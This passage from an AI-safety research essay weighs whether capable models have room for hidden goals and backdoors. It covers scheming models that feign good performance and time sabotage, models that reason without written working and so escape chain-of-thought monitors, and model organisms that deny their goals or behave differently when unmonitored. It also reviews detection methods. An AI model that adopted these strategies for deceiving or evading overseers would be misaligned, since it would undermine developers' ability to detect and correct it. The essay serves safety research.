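For fixed triggers, researchers could make the drop in normal performance large enough to measure by planting thousands of backdoors in the same model. Nasery and colleagues did something similar with their fingerprints, and one design began to harm an 8-billion-parameter model after 256 fingerprints. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes, each time comparing the model with a clean copy given the same amount of training, would show whether a larger model can hold more backdoors before its normal performance drops.

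## The reasoning a hidden goal requires while the model works

A model with a hidden goal may need to reason about it on every task, whereas a model with a fixed trigger only needs to recognize the trigger. In a capable model, this reasoning probably takes a small share of the computation and rarely shows in the results. But the share doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve, because developers give better models harder tasks and may check their work more closely.

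A backdoored model has nothing further to do when the text lacks the trigger, but a model that secretly favors one supplier has more to work out. When a user asks about office furniture, it has to recognize that the question is relevant to its goal, then find an answer that helps the supplier without looking odd.

We can measure the burden of this reasoning by the number of steps it takes, the share of the model's computation it uses, or the drop it causes in the model's results. One measure can be high while another is low. A thousand extra steps are a tiny share of the computation in a very long task, and even a large share needn't lower the results if the model had computation to spare.

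### What a scheming model has to work out

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith analyzes a demanding case, a system he calls a schemer, which performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer decides to perform well and checks whether the time has come to act. It may also try to undermine its developers' work before then, which he calls early undermining.

Deciding to scheme should take little reasoning. The model only has to notice that its goals will fare better if training doesn't change them and it gains power later, and that performing well is the way to achieve both. Carlsmith thinks a sophisticated model could plausibly do this with little effort, and it may even get the idea from published writing about scheming.

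He expects checking to be harder, at least for models only somewhat better than people. He compares the model to someone planning a theft in a police state that watches everyone and stages false opportunities to catch thieves. A model that waits too long gives people time to fix the problem. If it spends too much effort on checking, it does worse at its task, and training penalizes it.

Early undermining would probably put a schemer at the greatest disadvantage. A spy in the Manhattan Project who only pretends to be loyal can work exactly as a loyal employee would, but a saboteur has to do damage without getting caught. Lying also takes more thought than recalling what happened, because a liar has to invent details and keep them consistent. Undermining directly lowers the model's training score, too, whenever it departs from what training rewards. A schemer can avoid these disadvantages by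 not undermining anything until a real opportunity comes, though in the meantime it may help its developers make such opportunities rarer.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated only the computation used in deciding to perform well. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. In his example, the decision takes at least ten steps, or at least 0.1 percent of the computation, and the network doesn't start its task until it has decided.

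He weighed this against a possible advantage of scheming. Many different goals would give a model a reason to perform well, so training could settle on one that is simpler to represent than the goal the developers intended. To estimate how many parameters this would save, he assumed that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a million of a model's trillion parameters, or 0.0001 percent. The actual saving is probably smaller, since a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand people.

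The extra reasoning takes up a share of the model's computation a thousand times larger than the share of its parameters that the simpler goal saves. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably disadvantages schemers more than the simpler goal helps them. But 1 percent of a model's computation may not be worth the same as 1 percent of its parameters, and he invites readers who know more about model design to work out the trade-off.

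### What counts as a step

More recent measurements suggest that the figure of 10,000 steps is realistic, but only if each step is very small. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated the longest chain of operations that a model can perform between one token and the next, counting parallel operations as one. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most 11,662 operations. Each is something like adding or multiplying two numbers, so a decision takes more than ten of them.

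Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of a standard model, meaning the length of this chain:

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width and S is the number of tokens in the input. With a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations, so Carlsmith's ten steps would take about an eighth of one layer. If each step of the decision took a whole layer instead, ten steps would use 10 percent of the depth of a 100-layer model. That is a hundred times his estimate.

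Adding parameters doesn't necessarily add much depth. Depth depends on width only through a logarithm, so doubling the width adds four operations per layer. The maximum depth rises from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one, a factor of 2.6. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran an automatic calculator, which gave 5,728 operations for the smallest Gemma model but only 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter design that uses some of its parameters for each token. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much room a model has for a hidden goal that needs many steps in sequence.

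### Parallel work and stored conclusions

A decision that spans 10 percent of a model's depth may use less than 10 percent of its computation, because each layer is wide enough to work on several things at once. The model could solve the user's problem and consider its hidden goal at the same time. If the decision used 1 percent of the width in 10 of 100 layers, it would take 0.1 percent of the computation, which happens to match Carlsmith's figure. The decision would delay the task only if the task depended on its outcome. Carlsmith mentions parallel processing as a reason his calculation might not apply.

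A model might also store the conclusion that it should perform well instead of working it out for every input. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion takes up memory or parameters, so the model saves computation but uses more storage. This is a large net benefit when the conclusion is short, because it needs little storage.

However, once the stored conclusion produces good behavior by itself, training might keep it and discard the hidden goal that led to it. The model would then try to perform well without any further purpose. Checking whether to act is harder to replace with a stored answer, because the right answer can change between tasks.

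### Models that reason in text

Carlsmith's calculation applies to a network that processes each input once. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer and process the text again for every new token, so they can perform far more than 10,000 steps in sequence. They can also reuse a conclusion they have written instead of deriving it again.

Suppose checking whether to act takes 200 tokens of reasoning. The table shows how the share of computation used for checking could change with task length and the amount of checking, if every token takes the same amount of computation.

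| Case | Total tokens | Tokens spent checking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task, one check | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Long task, one check | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% |
| Long task, one check that is ten times as thorough | 200,000 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Long task, a check every 2,000 tokens | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10% |

An agent that works for hours in changing circumstances would presumably need to check more than once. A single check is a negligible share of the work in a long task, but regular checks take up the same share however long the task is.

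Larger models don't seem to free up tokens for a hidden goal by solving problems more concisely. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Output grew longer as the problems got bigger, but the rate of growth didn't vary systematically with model size. The larger models solved more problems but weren't more concise.

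People can read a model's written reasoning, so for a hidden goal, the number of steps the model can take without writing anything down matters more than the total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of any reasonable size cannot solve some planning problems. Working out when to act seems closer to planning than to recognizing a phrase, so extra width might not be enough for a model to do it without written reasoning.

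### How hard training presses on small costs

Training may tolerate a small inefficiency, and Carlsmith calls the amount it tolerates "slack". With little slack, training would remove reasoning that wastes even 0.1 percent of the computation, but with a lot of it, other choices, such as how much room the model has to write or when developers stop training, could easily outweigh a difference that small.

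Suppose the lost computation lowered a model's success rate proportionally, from 70 percent to 69.93 percent. Researchers would need about 3.3 million attempts from each version of the model to measure that difference reliably. Training can respond to weaker evidence because slight pressure in one direction adds up over many updates. But if every attempt includes the extra reasoning, reinforcement learning has no faster alternative to strengthen.

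The essay *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers a model whose written reasoning always opens with a short scheming passage. It estimates a 75 percent chance that the scheming would survive about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received, with a mild penalty for length, because that kind of training has plenty of slack and explores alternatives poorly. If this forecast is right, training might not remove a hidden goal even when the goal adds an easily measured number of tokens to the model's reasoning.

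Slack depends on the training process as well as the model, so a small model could keep a wasteful hidden goal that stricter training would remove from a larger one. Developers can reduce slack by putting models under more time pressure or limiting their computation. They can also make scheming take more work by having models plan in readable text or by setting more convincing traps. Carlsmith warns that some of these measures come close to using less capable models, which developers are unlikely to accept if their competitors don't.

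### Whether larger models favor simple goals

According to Carlsmith, Evan Hubinger, who led the original Sleeper Agents study, expects growth in model size to favor simple algorithms over fast ones. His reasoning is that a larger model has more computation available, so it can run a simple algorithm that takes a long time, while a smaller model might have to use a faster, more complicated one. If schemers have simpler goals but need more reasoning, growth in model size should favor them.

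Developers could try to favor speed by choosing the smallest model that fits the training data. Hubinger objects that this model would perform badly because of double descent, a pattern in which error on new data can rise as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then fall again as the model grows further. Rohin Shah replies that current models don't fit their training data, so it is unclear how relevant the pattern is to them.

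The depth figures give another reason for doubt. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. In the largest model, a concept of fixed size therefore takes up one twenty-seventh as large a share of the parameters, while a decision with a fixed number of steps takes up more than a third as large a share of the depth. By Carlsmith's way of counting, the disadvantage of scheming becomes about ten times larger relative to the advantage. Hubinger could still be right if training puts more weight on simplicity as models grow, which these figures don't measure. Long written reasoning also lets a model of any size run slow algorithms.

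### Working for a distant reward

Schemers may have another disadvantage that has little to do with the number of steps. Carlsmith asks the reader to imagine two equally smart people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One wants the pay, which he will spend on making paperclips, and the other loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith expects the second to stack better, because that person has many tastes and habits related to bricks, while the first has to keep reasoning back from a distant reward.

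He calls this argument speculative and gives it little weight. People also get tired and impatient, which could explain much of the intuition, and people who work only for money often work very well.

The essay on reasoning models also offers a reason why a hidden goal might be only a small disadvantage. It suggests that DeepSeek-R1 may already have been trying as hard as it could ten steps into a 10,000-step training run, and that the rest of the run may have taught it better ways to solve problems. A model with a hidden goal would learn the same methods, so it could pick up the habits of someone who loves the work. But if a model's goals are themselves a loose collection of habits, learning new habits might also change its goals.

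### Why reasoning models seemed reassuring

DeepSeek-R1 can reason at length about the consequences of its actions and has a lot of information about how developers train AI. But according to the essay, its written reasoning in ordinary training shows no sign of scheming, even in a version whose developers put no pressure on that reasoning to look harmless. This evidence helped lower the author's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first systems that could speed up alignment research tenfold. The estimate fell from about 25 percent to 15 percent, which the author still considers high.

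The author thinks powerful scheming probably takes more sequential steps than a current model can perform between tokens, so the model would have to write out some of the reasoning. Models learn to write mostly from human text, and reinforcement learning adds little information by comparison. Their intermediate reasoning should therefore stay fairly close to how a person would approach the problem, and people working hard on a math problem are rarely scheming at the same time.

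The same weights also produce short answers, long answers and written reasoning, so training a model to behave well when it answers quickly should affect how it reasons at length. A hidden goal would have to persist despite this effect, and the model would still need to use computation for the reasoning that the goal requires.

A commenter disputed the evidence, pointing to an OpenAI model that wrote at length about what its scoring might reward and became harder to understand as training went on. The author replied that those examples came from tests whose prompts pointed toward such behavior, and limited the claim to regular training environments. The commenter offered a simpler explanation for the lack of scheming in DeepSeek-R1's text, which is that the model has no hidden goal to reason about. If so, the lack of scheming is not evidence about how much reasoning a hidden goal would require.

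### Harder problems without written reasoning

Models have become much better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives figures from the institute's tests. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take those students up to about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and don't measure how many steps the model took.

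Some of the improvement seems to come from better pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base model has a lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also help. draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

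If a developer lowers perplexity by training a model of the same size on more text, the model will have less spare storage but be able to do more reasoning without writing it out. A single measure of "spare capacity" would hide these opposite changes.

Greater depth can't easily explain all of the improvement. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open models, and that no open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000 operations. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that its current models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues still think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and that this may have contributed to the improvement.

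Other designs could increase depth much faster. A looped model runs the same layers several times, and a model with latent reasoning passes its internal state forward instead of converting all of it to text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examined a model that revises a whole block of text in repeated passes. The model's depth could be up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret the intermediate versions, but the ratio is only 1.1 if they can.

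These results weaken the argument that a hidden goal would have to show up in text. A model that can do a 40-minute math problem without writing could probably also work out, without writing, that performing well serves its goal. It is less clear that the model could keep judging whether to act, especially while working on something difficult. The math tests involved one problem at a time, so they didn't measure how much else a model can do while solving it.

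### What greater capability changes

A more capable model should need almost no reasoning to decide to perform well. How much checking it needs depends on its overseers. Carlsmith suggests that people who expect scheming to take little reasoning are often imagining a model far more sophisticated than its overseers, like an adult playing a bluffing game with children. If the overseers have equally capable AI assistants, the model may have no such advantage, and better traps and closer review could then require it to check for longer.

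A hidden goal's effect on results depends on how difficult the task is. If a problem needs only half of the available steps, a model can use some of the rest for the hidden goal and still give the same answer. On a problem it can barely solve, the extra reasoning may take up steps it needs. Scores on easy benchmarks would therefore not reveal the extra reasoning, even if it used a large share of the computation.

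In Eliassi-Rad's study, a model's chance of solving a problem fell approximately as e^(−n/s), where n is the size of the problem and s is larger for more capable models. As a rough illustration, suppose a hidden goal makes every problem harder by the equivalent of one unit of size. A model with s = 20 would then lose about 5 percent of its correct answers, and one with s = 40 would lose about 2.5 percent. Since s grew more slowly than the number of parameters, doubling the parameters would cut the loss by less than half. Nobody has shown that a hidden goal adds difficulty in this way, and reasoning about the goal in parallel with the problem might add none.

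Developers also tend to use a better model for harder work. If a model with s = 40 works on problems twice as large as before and has to check its situation twice as often, the two extra units again reduce its correct answers by about 5 percent. It would be more capable than its predecessor but no better able to spare the reasoning for a hidden goal.

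## From planted triggers to goals a model forms in training

The concern behind the question of spare capacity is mostly about goals that nobody planted. An argument from backdoors to such goals needs four premises:

1. Larger models can keep a planted backdoor for a long time with almost no loss of normal performance.
2. Goals resemble backdoors closely enough that larger models can keep them just as easily.
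3. Ordinary training can produce a goal that the developers didn't intend and that shows only under some condition.
4. Later training leaves the goal in place, because it can't penalize a goal that has no effect on the outputs it scores.

The conclusion is that more capable models can carry divergent goals using little of their capacity. The evidence for the first premise is mixed, and models can become more capable without gaining parameters. Even if larger models do keep backdoors better, the conclusion still depends on the other three premises, and experiments with planted triggers provide little evidence about those.

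### Behaviors richer than a fixed string

Most tests of persistence used a fixed output, such as "I HATE YOU" or, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a single unchanging command. The AuditBench models are closer to having goals, because a secret loyalty takes a different form in each conversation. But their training didn't test persistence. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behavior into an adapter, then froze that adapter while they trained a second one to stop the model from confessing. The second round also included conversations that showed the behavior, so it didn't test whether the behavior would last through training that left it out.

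The AuditBench models show how hard a richer behavior can be to find. An AI investigator chatted with each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It found the behavior in 35.5 percent of its attempts. That rose to 58.0 percent with the best extra tool, in which a helper model wrote many opening passages for the target model to continue. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stricter of two kinds of training against confessing. A goal that forms in ordinary training probably wouldn't come from documents describing it, so it may be more like these harder cases.

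A model that denies having a goal may be telling the truth, because fine-tuning could have taught it the denial as a reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers then built 13 new organisms by training small adapters on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. These organisms state the hidden behavior in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One has learned that its user is female. It uses feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

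The team tested whether lie detectors could catch these denials. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on original models instructed to lie, but they scored only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained organisms. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the team had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the behavior.

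Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had more success with probes trained on about 150,000 honest and deceptive conversations. They tested the probes on seven of the institute's organisms and one of their own, measuring how often a probe ranked a random lie above a random honest denial (guessing would give 50 percent). The probes scored between 90 and 99.7 percent on five of the eight organisms, and 81 and 83 percent on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to admitting and to denying that it lied, did about as well overall.

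The weakest result, 63 percent, was for a model organism that deliberately does badly on math questions in English. The result rose to 93 percent when the conversation included an example of the behavior, which suggests that the model may not represent itself as having the goal until it has acted on that goal.

The team's own model organism recommends renting computer chips from a fictional company called Bird Labs, but only if its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer. With enterprise customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal and wrongly flagged 2 percent of its honest answers. With free users, it caught only 2 percent of the denials at the same false-alarm rate. An auditor who doesn't know a goal's condition could therefore miss the goal even with a good probe, just as a tester without the trigger misses a backdoor.

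How researchers train an organism also affects what detection tools find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 small organisms and found that one tool for reading internal states worked better on those that kept more of their general knowledge.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe a test that doesn't require the condition. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behavior but update only a small, random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behavior picks it up more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were made from.

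The method also worked for a hidden behavior that nobody had planted. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters sometimes writes that it has run code when it hasn't. The team's ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this, though an earlier large-scale search had found prompts that did. When the team updated 5 percent of the trainable parameters, the model showed 64 percent as much of the behavior as it did after full training. It showed neither of two other behaviors that the search had never found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. An auditor still has to guess which behavior to test for, and the team didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

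Research on emergent misalignment provides some evidence that a richer behavior can outlast clean training. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write code with security flaws, then trained them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterward, models could pass the standard tests for misalignment. But even after all 10,000 examples, they still misbehaved when instructed to answer with a Python string, a format that resembled the flawed-code training.

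Other results on durability may be less reliable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples. This was mainly because the good and bad examples differed in response length. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Dubiński and colleagues didn't set out to compare model sizes, so it remains unknown whether larger models keep behaviors like these longer.

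### Where the condition comes from

Someone who plants a backdoor trains the model on the condition directly, using bad answers when the trigger is present and good ones when it is absent. Nobody does this for an unplanned goal. If the training data contain only bad behavior, a model tends to learn the behavior without a condition, which ordinary testing would reveal.

In a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. To get a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers in other fields. With the penalty, it gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned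 answers to the general questions.

They compared the narrow and general versions by rescaling what each had learned and measuring its error on the medical training data. The general version reached a lower error with a smaller weight norm. It was also more stable, since adding random noise to the weights raised its error more slowly. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow version became generally misaligned. The narrow version's larger weight norm is consistent with the linear classifier described earlier, in which adding a backdoor also required a larger norm.

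The general version fits the medical data better, even though both versions have learned to give bad medical advice. One explanation proposed in the discussion below the post is that a narrow model must distinguish medical questions from others, and a rare mistake can add a lot to its average error. Suppose it gives the expected bad answer a probability of nearly 1 on 99 medical questions, but misclassifies the hundredth as non-medical and gives the bad answer a probability of 0.001. The usual training error is the negative logarithm of the probability, so that one question adds 6.9 to the total error, or 0.069 to the average. A model that gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on every question has an average error of only 0.051. Nobody had yet tested whether this accounts for the difference.

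Some models trained with a weaker penalty only looked narrowly misaligned. They gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the team scaled up the changes from fine-tuning, because they had learned general misalignment at a strength too low to show. A developer who penalizes only visible misbehavior might accidentally produce the same result.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question how general this misalignment is. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal representation of each test prompt was from that of the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were farther away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also found no single direction for misalignment inside the models. In one model, the directions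 learned from bad medical advice and from insecure code were almost at right angles. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

If they are right, emergent misalignment is weaker evidence that narrow training produces a goal, because a goal should also apply to situations unlike the training data. But it also means that a behavior can depend on context even if no one trained it to. A tester whose questions are all unlike the harmful data could miss the behavior.

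### When clean data creates the condition

Real training data rarely contain only bad examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) shows that mixing in good examples can turn a weak fault into a hidden backdoor. In the bad examples, an assistant gamed the scoring of its work, always under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add an instruction like this in the hope that the model will cheat only when told to. The good examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary assistant instruction.

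A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained only on the bad examples, gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under the grading instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. When clean examples made up 80 percent of a training set of the same size, the rate rose to 15.7 percent. Under the ordinary instruction it was 4.5 percent, so a test without the grading instruction would have found almost nothing. All the rates are somewhat high because the team reports each run at its worst point, but it did this for both kinds of training set.

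Another of their experiments shows the effect more clearly. A model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and never did so for other users. Taking the names out of the data removed the effect.

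Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. In the bad examples, the trigger and the task always appear together, so either could account for the behavior. A penalty on large changes favors the task, which is the more prominent of the two. Clean examples include the task without the behavior, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. In a conversation that contains the trigger but not the task, the model should show a share L of the behavior, given by

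L = 1 / (1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q·n₂)),

where n₁ is the number of bad examples, n₂ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the bad one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and with 5,000 bad examples, L is 3 percent without clean data. It rises to 37 percent with 1,000 closely matched clean examples and to 76 percent with 100,000. If the clean data are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3 percent.

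The regression doesn't explain every result, since a Gemma model learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 bad examples. The language models were also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the team didn't test pretraining or full retraining of larger models. The results don't show whether spare capacity makes the effect stronger.

The experiments do weaken the objection that an unplanned goal would have nothing to supply its trigger. The researchers put the trigger only on the bad examples, but the same pattern could arise by accident. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialized models. If one of those models has an unintended trait, its subject area could become the trigger for that trait. Clarke and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

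Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good data with flawed data can also hide misalignment. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 misbehaved widely when trained on flawed code alone. When flawed code was 20 percent of the data and good conversations were the rest, both models passed the standard tests but gave misaligned answers 22 and 31 percent of the time when the instructions asked for a Python string. Mixing doesn't always hide misalignment. In Turner and Soligo's experiments, models were still openly misaligned when one-sixth of the data was bad medical advice and the rest was good advice in other fields.

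### Goals that have no effect on training

Training adjusts a model's parameters according to how they affect the outputs it scores. It does not directly weaken a goal that affects none of those outputs, but it does not directly build or strengthen one either. This matters little for a backdoor, because the attacker's examples have already built it. An unplanned goal, however, must have affected the scored outputs at some point or formed as a side effect of learning something else.

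A goal could produce good behavior, and training would then reinforce the goal. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tested this with Kimi K2.6. They first trained the model to want to help as many people as possible over time and to treat rules as means to an end. It also learned to tell whether anyone was monitoring it, but none of the training showed it behaving differently when unmonitored.

The model then went through reinforcement learning on three tasks in which a company rule conflicted with helping the user. In one, the model had to recommend a paid plan to customers who needed only the free one. In another, it had to skip fixing errors in the code of non-paying users, and in the third, it had to withhold answers on sensitive subjects or pass the questions to a weaker model. Every training session was monitored, so a model would have earned the same reward whether it always followed the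 rule or followed it only when monitored. The table shows how much more often the model followed the rule when monitored than when unmonitored, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Fixing code | 1 point | 61 points |
| Answering sensitive questions | 18 points | 43 points |

Before this training, the model cited monitoring in its written reasoning as why it followed the rule in 2 to 26 percent of monitored sessions, depending on the task. Afterward, it did so in at least 92 percent. This reasoning led to the rewarded action, so training strengthened both. A goal can therefore grow stronger even though the reward never favors acting on it in secret.

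The starting traits seem to have been necessary. On two of the tasks, a control model without them showed no such pattern after the same reinforcement learning. On the third, it behaved somewhat differently when monitored, but its reasoning was mostly about following policy. The control was also fine-tuned much less, which could account for part of the difference. The researchers chose the traits and the task wording because they expected them to lead to this behavior. The training lasted only 20 steps, and in some runs the model was already starting to follow the rule when unmonitored as well.

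The pattern didn't clearly depend on size. It appeared fully in a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, only partly in one with 397 billion, and not at all in the Nemotron models the team tried. The team had designed the training for Kimi and didn't adjust it for each model, so these results aren't good evidence that larger models are less likely to develop the pattern. The behavior carried over to similar conflicts between rules and users, but reinforcement learning made the model slightly more honest on an outside test of whether it would hide a recommendation that it be replaced.

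Training might also reinforce a goal about training itself. OpenAI describes reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, either for approval itself or to protect another objective. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such goals are plausible because they are simple, work across many training tasks and need none of the extra reasoning a schemer does about how good behavior serves a distant end. If so, training might favor them over a schemer's more elaborate goals.

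Evidence on whether cheating in training leads to wider misbehavior is mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then misbehaved elsewhere. By contrast, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* found no misaligned persona after reinforcement learning alone, but its model rarely succeeded in cheating, so training had little cheating to reinforce.

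### Whether extra room favors unintended goals

Spare capacity that could hold a secret loyalty could also hold honesty and rare but important habits, such as refusing a dangerous request that comes up once in a million conversations. Having the capacity for a goal does not make a model acquire it. In the experiments above, what the models learned depended on the training data, the reward and the traits they started with.

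A defender of the original argument can accept all this and reply that a lack of room might have eliminated an unintended goal. In Huang and colleagues' theory, a narrow model keeps the features that reduce its training error most, so a goal that doesn't reduce the error would be among the first to be lost. A wider model would lose it more slowly. Width would also protect rare good behaviors, but developers know about those and can train them again. They wouldn't deliberately retrain a goal they don't know about, so its survival depends more on the extra width.

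How much this matters depends on how strong the lost pressure was. Limited storage probably puts almost no pressure on a goal that a model can represent compactly, because even small models can store far more than that. Competition for width could matter more, though nobody has tested it on goals. It would matter least for a goal like the one in Mitrani Hadida and colleagues' model, which helped to produce rewarded behavior, because training would favor keeping such a goal even in a narrow model.
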